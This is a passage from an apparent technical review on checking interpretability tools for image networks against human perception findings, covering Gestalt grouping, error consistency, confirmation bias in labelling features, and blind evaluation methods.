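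To find out whether the network uses the features, the team could delete them and repeat the behavioural tests. Suppose the network originally classifies by shape in 22% of the conflict images that it classifies by either shape or texture. If deleting the 400 features lowers this to 5%, and deleting 400 others with similar activity has little effect, the network was probably using the first 400. The team would have to report the numbers of shape and texture classifications separately, since the percentage could also fall because texture classifications became more common.

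If nothing changes, the features might still matter on other images. In the toy network, deleting the shape evidence changes no decision on conflict images or ordinary photographs, because texture determines the answer in both. The deletion matters only when texture is missing, because the network then has to guess. The team should therefore also delete the features while the network classifies photographs with reduced texture, and compare the loss with that on the original photographs.

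## Perceptual grouping: human findings that many networks lack

Perceptual grouping is the tendency to see some parts of a picture as belonging together. Gestalt psychologists described its main principles in the early twentieth century, and the basic findings have held up since. Several studies have found that image networks lack some of these human grouping effects. Researchers can use such cases to check whether a feature-discovery tool reports a human-like mechanism in a network that lacks one.

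### Four principles and amodal completion

*Investigating the Gestalt Principle of Closure in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) lists these four principles among the classic laws of grouping:

- Proximity: elements that are close together form a group. Six squares in a row, with a wide gap after the third, look like two sets of three.
- Similarity: elements that look alike form a group. In a scatterplot, the red points look like one series even when blue points lie among them.
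- Good continuation: elements along a smooth path form a group. A row of dots along a curve looks like a single line.
- Closure: people complete figures that have gaps. Short arcs spaced around a ring look like a circle, but the same arcs in jumbled positions do not.

Amodal completion is the perception of a whole object when another object hides part of it. *MindSet* (Biscione, Montero and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1998 experiment in which people searched for a notched black square among complete black squares. They found it quickly when the notch was plainly visible. The search took much longer when a white disc touched the notch, because the target then looked like a complete square with one corner behind the disc and no longer stood out.

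Psychologists can also measure grouping with a few dots. They start with two pictures that each contain one dot, in different places, and add a second dot at the same place in both. The added dot doesn't distinguish the pictures by itself, but it creates a new relation, such as the distance between the dots. *Mixed Evidence for Gestalt Grouping in Deep Neural Networks* (Biscione and Bowers, 2022) reviews experiments in which people had to find the odd picture among four. People were 0.38 seconds faster when added dots made the pictures differ in proximity, 0.36 seconds faster when the pictures differed in whether three dots formed a straight line, and 0.22 seconds faster when they differed in orientation.

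### Grouping tests on networks

Biscione and Bowers ran these stimuli through 16 networks. For each layer, they measured the distance between a network's activations for the two pictures and checked whether the added dot increased it. Convolutional networks showed human-like effects for all three relations, but only at the output layer. With more complex line figures, most networks showed the effect for only a few sets.

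Psychologists generally think that people group elements before they recognise objects, because grouping helps recognition. No network showed grouping in its early or intermediate layers, so if an SAE applied to a middle layer of one of these networks yields no grouping feature, that is not evidence that the SAE failed.

MindSet: Vision, first posted in 2024, is a broader toolbox with stimuli for 30 psychological findings. Biscione, Montero and colleagues ran nine of the experiments on 15 networks, including ResNets, ConvNeXts and vision transformers, using three methods. For some experiments, they compared a network's activations for pairs of images. For three illusions, they trained a small decoder to read a property such as line length from the activations. They trained it on scrambled pictures that do not produce the illusion, then tested it on pictures that do. For altered drawings,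 such as outlines made of dots, they checked whether the correct category was among the network's top five guesses.

| Experiment | Human result | Result for the networks |
|---|---|---|
| Amodal completion | A partly hidden square looks more like a whole square than a notched one does | Human-like |
| Straight and curved parts | A change from straight to curved is easier to notice than a change in the amount of curvature | Human-like |
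| Relations between parts | Moving a part from above another to below it is easier to notice than a shift that keeps the relation | Not human-like |
| Müller-Lyer illusion | A line looks longer with outward-pointing fins than with inward-pointing ones | Mostly absent |
| Ebbinghaus illusion | A circle looks larger when small circles surround it than when large ones do | Mixed |
| Jastrow illusion | The lower of two identical arcs looks longer | Present in most, but sometimes far too large |
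| Altered drawings (three experiments) | People name over 90% correctly | Well below people |

These results come from whichever layer of each network showed the largest difference between conditions. With dozens of layers to choose from, some will show a difference by luck, and Biscione and colleagues report that some of the human-like results broke down under closer analysis. The amodal completion result also conflicts with an earlier study they cite, which found no sign of it in VGG-16. A team could not safely assume that a new network has or lacks amodal completion.

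Other studies have found grouping inside networks. *Neural Networks Trained on Natural Scenes Exhibit Gestalt Closure* (2019) reports that a convolutional network's internal activity reflected closure in displays of edge fragments. In *From Local Cues to Global Percepts*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) examined a vision transformer that had learned to fill in missing patches of photographs. They showed it the Kanizsa figure, in which three discs with wedges cut out make people see an undrawn triangle. Activity in certain attention heads, which pass information between patches, distinguished the triangle from its surroundings only when the wedges lined up. They displayed selected heads, so the results don't show how common such heads are.

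In *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers* (Adeli, Ahn and colleagues, 2026), 72 students judged whether two dots on a photograph lay on the same object. The researchers trained a small classifier to make the same judgment from a network's activations at the two dots. The classifier was right 91.9% of the time with DINOv3, but only about 71% of the time with transformers of the same size trained on category labels. DINOv3 also best predicted how long people took to answer.

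This seems to contradict Biscione and Bowers, who found self-supervised networks and vision transformers less human-like than convolutional ones. But the newer study includes much later models and uses very different stimuli. Two patches of an elephant share colour and texture as well as an outline, so a network could succeed on photographs without grouping dots on a blank background as people do.

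### Accuracy and error consistency

In August 2026, Athreya and Malladi published *More Accurate, Less Human*, which compares 45 models with existing human data on four tasks:

- choose the odd one out of three colours
- count the colour series in a scatterplot
- name an object from its filled silhouette, with 16 categories to choose from
- choose the odd one out of three photographed objects.

The silhouette task provides the study's main result, because it has both correct answers and responses from ten people to each image. This made it possible to measure error consistency, the extent to which a model fails on the same images as people do. If two observers answer correctly on proportions m and p of the images, and their errors are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong at the rate

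c = mp + (1 − m)(1 − p)

Error consistency, κ, adjusts their observed agreement rate for this chance rate, using the same formula as Fleiss' kappa in the previous section. Suppose a person and a model each get 8 of 10 images right. Then c = 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. If they miss the same two images, they agree on every image and κ = 1. If they miss different images, their accuracy is the same, but they agree on only 60% of the 10 images and κ = (0.6 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = −0.25.

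The average error consistency between two people was 0.489, which Athreya and Malladi treat as the human ceiling. Individual pairs ranged from 0.15 to 0.81. Of the 45 models, 34 were more accurate than the people, but 30 of those fell below the ceiling, typically reaching about 78% of it. The other four, all closed commercial models, reached or exceeded it. Claude Opus 4.6, since superseded, had the highest score.

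The title overstates this result. Across the models, the rank correlation between accuracy and error consistency was 0.38, so more accurate models tended to be slightly more like people. The data do support the claim that accuracy is a poor guide to human likeness. Models' rankings on human likeness also varied with the task, with correlations between tasks ranging from 0.15 to 0.62.

Athreya and Malladi's study is weaker evidence about grouping itself. It uses silhouettes to test closure, but the outline of a filled silhouette has no gaps to close. Choosing the odd object out of three also depends partly on knowing what the objects are. A model could therefore do badly on these tasks and still complete a broken circle as people do.

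### The argument over prediction

Much of the evidence that networks resemble human vision comes from how well they predict brain activity or human errors. Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022) argue in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* that good predictions do not show that networks and human vision share a mechanism. For example, a digital clock perfectly predicts the time on a mechanical clock, although the two work differently.

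They support the argument with an experiment on representational similarity analysis, a common way to compare a network with a brain. Researchers measure how different the network's activity is for each pair of images, do the same for the brain, and correlate the two sets of differences. The experimenters added a small patch of pixels to each photograph, at a position that revealed the object's category, and trained a network that learned to rely on the patches. They could choose the positions to match data on brain activity in monkeys. If two categories produced similar activity in the monkeys' brains, for example, their patches could go close together. With suitable positions, the network matched the monkey data about as well as networks trained on ordinary photographs did, even though it was classifying objects by their patches.

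Bowers and colleagues want researchers to test networks with controlled experiments that change one property of an image at a time. They especially favour severe tests, which a model will probably fail if it is wrong. Uncrowding could serve as such a test. People find it harder to judge whether two short vertical lines are misaligned when a square surrounds them. Adding more squares beside the first makes the judgment easier again, apparently because the squares form a group separate from the lines. Standard networks do not reproduce this improvement.

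In *Let's move forward*, one of many replies to the article, DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues (2023) object that it disputes the leading models without offering alternatives, and that studying one phenomenon at a time fragments the field. They prefer to add more comparisons to Brain-Score, a public benchmark that ranks networks by how well they match brain and behavioural data. Brain-Score has since added several psychological experiments, three of which are also in MindSet.

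Golan and colleagues (2023) point out that networks, unlike most psychological theories, perform visual tasks and make predictions for any image. Researchers can therefore test them on both photographs and laboratory stimuli, and one network's failure helps them build a better one. Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos (2023) reject both hype and pessimism, since "today's limitations are often tomorrow's successes". Bowers and colleagues respond that they do not want to abandon networks, and they repeat that models should explain vision, not just predict data.

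Some evidence supports the reply that future networks may succeed where current ones fail. Four recent models reached the human ceiling on silhouettes, and newer self-supervised networks did better on the two-dot task. But these results do not weaken Bowers and colleagues' main argument, because a later network's success does not show that an earlier one shared a mechanism with people.

Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, think the overall trend has reversed. As networks improved to about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, they also became better at predicting the activity of neurons in monkeys' inferotemporal cortex, and the best explained roughly half of the variance. Beyond that point, more accurate networks predicted the neurons less well. EVA-02, a network from 2023 with superhuman accuracy, predicted them no better than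 a small network from 2019.

They also had people highlight the parts of a picture that matter for recognising the object, and compared these with the pixels that most affected each network's decision. Agreement again rose and then fell as accuracy improved, and some of the most accurate networks relied on backgrounds or watermarks. Training networks to use the regions that people had highlighted made them more human-like and improved their predictions of the monkey neurons' responses, so the divergence is not inevitable.

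Bowers and colleagues object that a high prediction score does not establish a shared mechanism. By the same reasoning, the falling score in this study's monkey data does not establish that a mechanism has disappeared. The comparison of image regions is more direct. A finding confirmed in one network may not hold in its more accurate successor, which matters for anyone who uses human findings to test interpretability tools.

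### Missing effects as negative controls

A negative control is a test in which the correct result is to find nothing. Suppose controlled experiments show that a network treats a partly hidden square no differently from a notched one. If a tool then reports a feature for "completed squares", either the tool's output or the human label for the feature is probably wrong. Grouping makes a good negative control because people do it automatically. Someone who looks at the images that most activate a feature will see whole squares behind discs, whether or not the network represents them.

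The usual known-answer tests use only networks that have the effect, so they can't measure how often a tool reports a feature that isn't there. Measuring that rate requires networks without the feature. Suppose a tool reports a completion feature in 90% of networks that have one, but also in 30% of networks that don't. A team running the usual test will see only the 90% success rate. If the team then applies the tool to a new network that is equally likely to have the feature or not, a positive report raises the probability that the feature is present from 50% to only 75% (0.45 / 0.60). If the false-report rate were 2%, the same report would raise it to about 98%.

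Untrained networks can also serve as negative controls, but they lack nearly all the features that training produces. A trained network that fails one grouping test still has many features for edges, textures and objects, which a tool could mistake for grouping, so it is a more realistic test of the tool.

### Components without the behaviour

The weak point in this argument is that it infers a missing mechanism from a missing effect. A network can encode information that its output doesn't use, as the shape-bias experiments showed, and it may also contain part of a grouping mechanism without grouping as people do. For example, a feature that detects the junctions where one outline disappears behind another would be useful for amodal completion. A tool that reports this feature in a network that doesn't complete squares may be right.

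The vision-language models in Athreya and Malladi's study may have information in their image encoders that does not reach their written answers. When choosing the odd object out, none of the seven open models scored above 39%, which is what always giving the same numbered answer would score. CLIP, an image encoder of the type that some of these models use, scored 50% when the researchers compared its activations directly. The comparison is not exact, because CLIP received the three pictures separately while the vision-language models had to interpret a numbered display. The researchers also did not test each model's own encoder.

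Tests on activations can also miss a component. Suppose a network has one feature that is 1 for whole and partly hidden squares, and 0 for notched ones. This feature adds 1 to the squared distance between a whole square and a notched one, and nothing to the squared distance between a whole square and a hidden one. Suppose all the other features together add 30 in the notched case and 40 in the hidden case, because the touching disc creates extra corners. The totals are then 31 and 40, so the hidden square measures as less similar to the whole square than the notched one does. The test would therefore miss amodal completion, although the network has a perfect feature for it.

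A missing effect is therefore a strong negative control only if it closely matches the tool's claim. If a network shows no Müller-Lyer illusion, this is evidence against a report that some feature makes its length estimates depend on the fins, but not against a report of a feature that represents fins. For a completion feature, the team should plot the feature's coefficient for whole, partly hidden and notched squares. If the coefficient is high for whole and partly hidden squares and low for notched ones, across many sizes and positions, the label is correct even though the network as a whole failed the test. If the feature responds equally to all three, the label is wrong.

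Networks whose design rules the component out, such as those limited to 9 × 9-pixel patches in the shape-bias studies, make a stronger control. If the arcs of a broken circle are 30 pixels apart, no feature computed within a patch can depend on how they are arranged, so a tool that reports a feature for the whole circle in the layers that process these patches must be wrong. The tool's false-report rate in these networks may still differ from its rate in ordinary networks, which can combine distant parts of an image and so have more complicated features that the tool could misread.

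## Confirmation bias toward human-like features

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, notice and report evidence that fits what one already expects. Researchers who expect a network to process images as people do can favour human-like features when they decide which features to inspect, what to call them and which results to publish. These decisions can distort their picture of the network even if the tool they use produces few false reports.

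### From choosing a finding to publishing a match

The bias can enter when a team chooses which human finding to test for, before anyone runs a tool. A team that wants a known answer will naturally pick a finding it thinks the network shares, so it is more likely to test for edges than for uncrowding. Even many successes with such findings give little idea of how much of human vision the network shares.

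The team then has to choose which features to inspect. Suppose one feature in 1,000 looks like a shadow detector in its most activating images purely by chance. A dictionary of 32,000 features will contain about 32 such features, more than enough to fill a figure, even if the network has no shadow detectors.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, warn that researchers who rely on visualisations may unintentionally cherry-pick examples and may see in them what they already believe, as in a Rorschach inkblot test. They also doubt that the units that are easiest to describe are the most important. Neurons that respond mainly to one category of image are attractive to study, but when Leavitt and Morcos trained networks with a penalty on this selectivity, it proved largely unnecessary, and some networks performed better without it.

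Researchers usually name a feature based on the few images that activate it most strongly, as they partly did for the depth families in DINOv2. Synthesised images can mislead too. Leavitt and Morcos repeat an example from Ferenc Huszár in which a neuron responds to random noise but its "optimal" image is a plain grey square.

Selective publication adds to this bias. Suppose 20 teams look for a human-like feature that their networks lack, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly finding it. On average, two teams will find a match, and the chance that at least one will is 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰). If only the teams that find a match publish, every paper on the subject will report that networks have the feature.

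### One task for people and a network

In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2025), Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues reduced some of these risks by treating a network like a participant in a psychology experiment. They used the odd-one-out task with three objects, where the third object gives context for judging how similar the other two are. In an example from *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), tomato and milk might go together when the third object is a table, since both are food, but perhaps not when it is wine, since milk and wine are both drinks.

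The human data were 4.7 million publicly available judgments about images of 1,854 objects. Mahner and colleagues used VGG-16 as the network, which neuroscientists often use as a model of vision. They recorded activations from the layer just before its output for 24,102 images of the same objects. For any three images, they treated the pair whose activations had the largest dot product as the most similar and the remaining image as the network's odd one out. They sampled 20 million such choices.

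They then fitted the same kind of model to both sets of choices. It gives each object i a list of non-negative weights wᵢ, one per dimension, and predicts how likely objects i and j are to go together when the third object is k:

P(i, j) = exp(wᵢ · wⱼ) / [exp(wᵢ · wⱼ) + exp(wᵢ · wₖ) + exp(wⱼ · wₖ)]

Suppose there are two dimensions, food and drink, and the weights are (2, 0) for tomato, (1, 2) for milk and for wine, and (0, 0) for table. When tomato and milk are compared with table, their dot product is 2 and the other two pairs have 0, so tomato and milk go together with probability 0.79. When wine replaces table, milk and wine have a dot product of 5 and the other two pairs have 2, so milk and wine go together with probability 0.91.

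The fitting procedure favours weights of zero, so that only a few dimensions describe each object. It started with 150 dimensions and removed those that helped describe very few objects, which left 68 for people and 70 for VGG-16. These accounted for 83% and 84% of the variance in similarity between images. The dimensions play the same role as an SAE's features, although the method learns them from choices rather than directly from activations. The method was not given a list of properties to look for, and it treated both sets of choices the same way.

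### Labels that passed the usual checks

Many of VGG-16's dimensions looked human-like. Twelve people viewed images from across a range of weights and labeled the dimensions with terms such as food, technology, round, green and stringy. Mahner and colleagues then checked some of the labels with three common interpretability techniques. They first trained a linear regression to predict each dimension from the network's activations, so that they could score new images on it.

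Grad-CAM highlights the parts of an image that most affect a chosen output, and the highlighted parts fitted the labels. Pictures made with an image generator to score as high as possible on a dimension also fitted the labels. When researchers changed the colour, shape or background of images, the scores mostly rose and fell as expected from the labels.

Mahner and colleagues also compared the two sets of dimensions directly. Without that comparison, a team could easily have reported that VGG-16 organises objects much as people do. Across all pairs of objects, similarity for people and similarity for the network correlated at 0.55. They also paired each human dimension with the network dimension that correlated most strongly with it. The best pairs had correlations of up to 0.80, and the rest declined gradually.

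Choosing the best of 70 candidate dimensions inflates a correlation, but with 1,854 objects, the best of 70 unrelated dimensions would typically reach only about 0.06. The resemblance is therefore real, though a correlation of 0.80 still leaves 36% of the variance unexplained.

Images chosen for scoring high on one dimension of a pair and low on the other showed how the human and network dimensions differed. The human dimension for animals was consistently high for animals, including some for which the network's counterpart was very low. The network's dimension was also high for things that are not animals, such as cages, mesh and various natural objects. Similarly, the human dimension for string was high mainly for string-like things, while the network's was also high for other objects, perhaps because they were thin and curvy.

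The earlier checks missed this because they tested only whether a dimension responds to the property in its label. Suppose 200 of the objects are animals, and 150 of them score high on a dimension, along with 100 other objects. If the 20 highest-scoring objects are all animals, people who see those images will label the dimension "animal". Generated images of animals will score high, and removing the animal from a picture will lower its score. But 40% of the high-scoring objects are not animals, and a quarter of the animals do not score high.

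### Visual and semantic dimensions

Two experts also rated each dimension as mainly visual, mainly semantic (about what an object is or what people know about it), mixed or unclear. They belonged to the research group but did not know whether a dimension came from people or a network. They agreed on 82% of ratings, and a third rater settled the rest. The dimensions from people were mostly semantic, while VGG-16 had many more visual and mixed ones. Four other networks showed the same visual bias, though it was weaker in CLIP, which learned from captioned images. An analysis that used text embeddings instead of raters gave a similar pattern.

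The difference also affected choices. Mahner and colleagues removed one dimension at a time and measured how much the predicted choice changed. Semantic dimensions influenced people's choices even more than the number of such dimensions suggested. In a sizable fraction of cases, people and VGG-16 chose the same odd one out for different reasons, so a test that compared only their answers would have counted those cases as matches.

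Mahner and colleagues' result concerns similarity judgments, so the visual bias does not show that human vision works differently from the network. People judging similarity can use everything they know about an object, including what it is for, whereas the network's "choices" are dot products from a single layer. Mahner and colleagues accept that people may also rely mainly on visual properties when they recognise objects quickly.

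Other kinds of models may come closer to people on this task. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes a study by Du and colleagues that used judgments about the same 1,854 objects from people and two now long outdated models, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0. The models' choices yielded 66 interpretable dimensions that aligned strongly with the human ones. These models learned from a great deal of human writing, so a more semantic organisation is unsurprising. Strong overall alignment can still hide mismatches like the cages in VGG-16's animal dimension.

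### "Elsewhere" features in DINOv2

VGG-16's animal dimension had a rough human counterpart, but Fel and colleagues found features in DINOv2 that match nothing in the usual catalogue of human perception. They ranked the SAE's features by importance to a linear classifier for ImageNet categories. For several categories, including rabbit, fox and cat, one of the top three was what they call an "Elsewhere" feature. In a picture of a rabbit on grass, such a feature is active on many of the grass patches but not on the rabbit. Removing the rabbit makes the activity on the grass disappear.

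A vision transformer can produce such a feature because its attention layers pass information between patches, so the activations for a patch of grass can carry information about a rabbit nearby. The classifier averages the activations of all patches, so evidence for "rabbit" is useful in any patch. Fel and colleagues suggest that spreading the evidence across patches may help when something hides part of the object.

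Fel and colleagues established the dependence on the object with RISE, a method that covers random parts of an image and records how a feature's activity changes. The importance of a location is the feature's average activity over all the masks that leave that location visible. Suppose a feature has an activity of 4 when the rabbit is visible and 0 otherwise, and half of the masks hide the rabbit. The rabbit's location then has an importance of 4, while a patch of grass has an importance of only 2, because the rabbit is hidden in half of the masks that leave the grass visible. They used 8,000 masked images for each explanation, and the object was consistently the most important region.

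A search guided by human findings would probably miss these features. Psychologists have no standard effect in which people perceive a patch of grass as "not the rabbit, though there is a rabbit". A team looking for object features would also tend to keep the features that are active on the object and discard the rest.

Even if the team noticed an "Elsewhere" feature, it could easily misread the heatmap. The feature is active on the grass because there is a rabbit elsewhere in the image, and the team would need both an activity map and a RISE map to see this. The activity map highlights only the grass, so the team could mistake the feature for a background detector and conclude that the network recognises rabbits by their surroundings. This mistake is plausible because some image classifiers do rely on backgrounds. If the team had only the RISE map, which highlights the rabbit, it could mistake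 the feature for an ordinary rabbit detector, which is also a familiar kind of feature.

Fel and colleagues interpret the pattern as a learned negation and a kind of "fuzzy spatial logic", which may also be too human a description. The pattern could instead come from the SAE's limit of about eight active features per patch. On the rabbit itself, features for ears, fur and eyes may fill those places, and a feature for "picture containing a rabbit" would then appear to avoid the rabbit. Researchers could check this by measuring the feature's strength on the rabbit before the SAE discards all but the largest values.

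Like DINOv2, CLIP has some features that are active away from the part of the image that causes their activity. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, inspected the first 100 SAE features in each layer of a CLIP vision transformer and found few of this kind in the early layers, but about 14% in layer 22. One was most active on a patch of background, although its activity depended on spilled pills and a frowning face elsewhere in the picture.

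Han and colleagues trace a feature's activity back through the network to the image patches that contributed to it. When they added patches to a blank image starting with those that contributed most, the feature's activity recovered much faster than when they started with the patches where the feature had been most active. Tracing requires extra computation for every feature and image. Researchers also still have to name the feature, and tracing cannot confirm that the name is right. Han and colleagues called the feature for pills and frowns "Despair", which is a guess about its meaning.

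### Human alignment and interpretability

Some researchers hope that making networks more human-like will make them easier to interpret. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (2025), for example, expects that adding human knowledge to networks will help make them more interpretable and robust. Colin, Oliver and Serre call this idea largely untested in *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* For six vision transformers, they compared how well people could locate each network's SAE features with how closely the network matched human similarity judgments.

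They used both coarse and fine similarity judgments. The coarse judgments are the odd-one-out choices that Mahner and colleagues analysed, which compare very different objects. The fine judgments concern small visual differences between similar pictures. The table gives the scores, and its location scores come from the longer study by Colin and colleagues. Guessing would score 50 for location and 33 for coarse similarity.

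| Network | Locating features | Coarse similarity | Fine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, supervised | 80.3 | 47.5 | 85.2 |
| ViT-B, supervised | 86.0 | 50.6 | 83.9 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 41.9 | 86.8 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 43.3 | 87.8 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 50.7 | 83.5 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 40.8 | 85.1 |

Networks that better matched the coarse similarity judgments had features that people located more accurately (correlation 0.84). For the fine similarity judgments, the correlation was −0.41, which is not significant with so few networks. How accurately people located the features had almost no correlation (0.14) with whether a network used the same parts of an image as people do.

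The positive result is fragile. Colin and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.84 in the longer study, but 0.84 is the ordinary correlation between the scores in the table. The rank correlation is 0.77, and with only six networks it would have to be about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. A different dataset of coarse judgments gave a correlation of 0.71, which was also not significant.

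The strongest predictor of interpretability was locality, meaning how much a feature's heatmap concentrates on a small part of the image. Locality correlated at 0.91 with accuracy in locating features and at 0.99 with how well people's descriptions fitted the images. A compact feature gives people something definite to point to and name, whether or not the network resembles people in other ways.

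If human-like features tend to be easier to understand, any study that excludes features that researchers cannot name will overestimate how human-like a network is. Suppose 300 of 1,000 features are human-like, and researchers can name 90% of them but only 30% of the other 700. They would name 270 human-like features and 210 others, so 56% of the named features would be human-like, compared with 30% of all features.

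### Scores that reward familiar features

Automatic scoring is less subjective than naming features, but its scores can still favour human-like ones. Network Dissection, a method from 2017, compares each neuron's activity with outlines people have drawn around labelled objects, parts and textures. It then ranks networks by how many neurons match a label closely enough. Colin and colleagues object that the list of labels limits what the method can find, and that matching a label is not the same as being interpretable.

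A scoring method can mistake an "Elsewhere" feature for a more familiar one. Suppose a picture has 100 patches, 20 of rabbit and 80 of grass, and the feature is active on 72 of the grass patches. By a common measure of overlap, the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover, the feature scores 0 with "rabbit" and 0.9 with "grass". A method that used only this picture would record the feature as a good grass detector, and the tool would get credit for finding something the network doesn't have. Pictures of grass without rabbits would reveal the error, but a feature with no matching label would only lower the tool's score.

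Scores that don't use labels can have a similar bias. *AutoPsych* (Issa, Liu and Klindt, 2026) uses models trained to imitate human judgments of visual similarity to test whether a feature's most activating images look alike. This is a reasonable way to estimate whether people would find the feature coherent without running a human study. It would be a poor measure of whether the feature is real, because a feature could track a property people don't notice with perfect consistency and still score badly. A researcher who used such a score to choose between SAEs would tend to choose the one with the most human-like features.

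### When human-like features are a reasonable expectation

Expecting human-like features can be justified, because people and image networks deal with the same kind of world and many of their problems may have the same good solutions. The clearest example is the edge filters that many methods learn from photographs.

Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, provide evidence that this extends beyond edges. They examined more than 200,000 dimensions, which were the principal components of each layer's activations in networks that differed in random starting weights, architecture or training task. For each dimension, they measured how well linear regression could predict it from the activations of other networks and, separately, from brain scans of eight people who had seen the same 872 photographs.

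Dimensions that more networks shared were also easier to predict from the brain, with rank correlations of 0.61–0.68 across the three sets of trained networks. Shared dimensions tend to have the most variance, and controlling for variance lowered the correlations to 0.29–0.40. When Chen and Bonner reduced each network to its five or ten most widely shared dimensions, its overall similarity to the brain hardly fell, and for the trained networks it rose slightly on average.

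The shared dimensions captured more than simple image statistics. In a late layer, the 100 most widely shared dimensions grouped photographs by subject, such as animals, food and sports. Their similarity structure correlated at 0.37 with one based on written captions, compared with 0.00 for the 100 least shared dimensions.

But most of the dimensions were close to zero on both measures, so neither the other networks nor the brain shared them. The chance that the brain shares a feature therefore depends on how a team chose it. It is fairly high for a dimension that recurs in many networks and much lower for one picked at random from a long list. Chen and Bonner did not use SAEs, and they note that sparse sets of features might reveal more sharing than principal components do.

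Some evidence also suggests that better networks are more human-like. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* reports that networks that generalise better also align better with one another and with human brain activity. This seems to conflict with Linsley and colleagues' finding that the most accurate networks have become worse at predicting the activity of monkey neurons, though the two studies measured different things.

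Even a reasonable prior expectation doesn't excuse a weak test. Suppose a match is three times as likely if the network has the feature as if it doesn't. A match would then raise the team's estimate from 80% to 92% for an expected edge feature, and from 10% to only 25% for an unusual one. These figures assume that the test could have failed. If the team would have accepted any of 50 features as a match, finding one may be almost as likely without the feature as with it, so the estimate should hardly change.

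### Predictions and rival explanations

Leavitt and Morcos recommend that researchers use intuition to form hypotheses, but then test them in ways that could prove them wrong. They base this partly on research into saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network's decision. Other researchers found that many of these maps looked much like the output of a simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all. The maps still looked sensible because edges stand out to people. Leavitt and Morcos conclude that these methods gave researchers the answer they hoped for, whether or not it was true.

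They show how to improve a hypothesis in steps. The claim that selective neurons are "the foundation" of a network's function is too vague to test. Predicting that such neurons exist is testable but weak, since they might exist without mattering. A better hypothesis predicts that deleting them will lower accuracy. The strongest version predicts a specific pattern. For example, deleting neurons selective for curves should lower accuracy on round objects, and the loss should be larger for more selective neurons. It also includes a rival hypothesis, that the network relies on directions spread across many neurons. If the rival is right, deleting those directions should do more damage than deleting single neurons. A fair comparison would need to match how much activity each deletion removes, since removing more activity may do more damage whatever that activity represents.

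The same approach would settle the "Elsewhere" case. A grass feature and an "Elsewhere" feature for rabbits give the same result for a rabbit on grass, so more pictures of rabbits on grass won't help, but two other kinds of picture would distinguish the features.

| Picture | Grass feature | "Elsewhere" feature for rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| Rabbit on grass | Active on the grass | Active on the grass |
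| Grass alone | Active on the grass | Inactive |
| Rabbit on sand | Inactive | Active on the sand |

Testing each rival explanation requires new images, and the team can test only the explanations it thinks of. The method Mahner and colleagues used partly solves this problem. They searched for images on which the human and network dimensions differed most, and found the cages and mesh without guessing them beforehand.

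To fix its predictions in advance, a team writes down which features it will test, which images it will use and what result would count as a failure. But a team that followed such a plan strictly would never have reported high-low frequency detectors. Nobody expected these detectors, and neuroscientists later found a parallel in mice. As a compromise, a team can explore freely with half of the images and test the resulting predictions on the other half, though each half then gives less precise results.

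### Blind naming and unmatched features

Researchers can make naming blind by mixing features from the network with features from people, other networks and deliberately meaningless sources, and hiding each feature's origin from the raters. The raters need an "unclear" option so that they don't have to invent a meaning. They should also see more than the top images. The people who labelled VGG-16's dimensions saw five rows of six images, from the highest weights down to the 32nd percentile. Even this range won't reveal everything, because the mismatches still didn't show in those labels.

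Blind naming is slow. If twelve people each spend one minute on each of 32,000 features, the work takes 6,400 hours and costs roughly $102,000 at about $16 an hour, the rate Colin and colleagues paid. A random sample of 300 features would take 60 hours and cost $960. Blinding also can't remove the preference for human concepts that all the raters share.

With a random sample, the team can also count the features that match nothing. If 60 of the 300 sampled features match a human finding, the team can estimate that 20% of the dictionary does, with a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points. It could not estimate this from a gallery of the 60 best matches. The team should also list the human findings for which it looked for a matching feature and found none.

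These counts depend on how close a match the team requires, so the team has to set the threshold before looking at the results. An unmatched feature may be an error by the tool, a real feature that people lack, or one that people have but nobody has described yet. Distinguishing these cases requires experiments on each feature, and a team can rarely run them for more than a few of the 240 unmatched features.

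## The cases compared: how much a match proves

A match between a tool's output and a finding about perception proves more in some of the seven cases than in others. The table compares the cases on four points: how firm the finding is, whether anyone showed without relying on the tool that the network shares it, whether it describes a feature or only a behaviour, and what the tool's result established.

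| Case | Finding in people or animals | Shown separately in the network? | Feature or behaviour? | What the tool's result established |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oriented edges | Very firm (cat and monkey V1) | Yes, in most trained networks | Feature, with a tuning curve | Little more than that the method is less limited than PCA |
| Curves | Firm that V4 has curvature-tuned cells, less so how many | Yes, in InceptionV1, from tuning curves and weights | Feature, but of uncertain form | Two kinds of tool recover curve orientation, but one reports many features and the other a single block |
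| High-low frequency | One recent study, in mice | Yes, in InceptionV1, before the mouse study | Feature | Nothing, since researchers found the detectors by hand |
| Depth cues | Firm, though specialists count the cues differently | Partly: DINOv2 contains the information | Behaviour | Three plausible families of features, named after the analysis |
| Colour and lighting | Firm, though its strength varies with the task | Only in networks trained for constancy | Behaviour | DINOv3 has blocks that follow lighting or brightness, which is not constancy |
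| Shape bias | Firm for naming objects | Disputed, and different in different networks | Behaviour | Nothing yet |
| Grouping | Firm | Some effects present, others missing | Behaviour | Nothing yet |

A match can prove little even when the biology is well established. V1 undoubtedly has cells tuned to oriented edges, but recovering edges reveals little about a tool. Curves are the only case in which researchers had measured the network separately, knew roughly which feature to look for and ran a feature-discovery tool. Even there, the detailed answer came from studying InceptionV1, not monkeys. The findings in the last four rows describe what people do, so a team has to guess which features would produce that behavior.

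### Likelihood ratios

Call a tool faithful if the features it reports are ones the network represents. The weight of a match then depends on the likelihood ratio:

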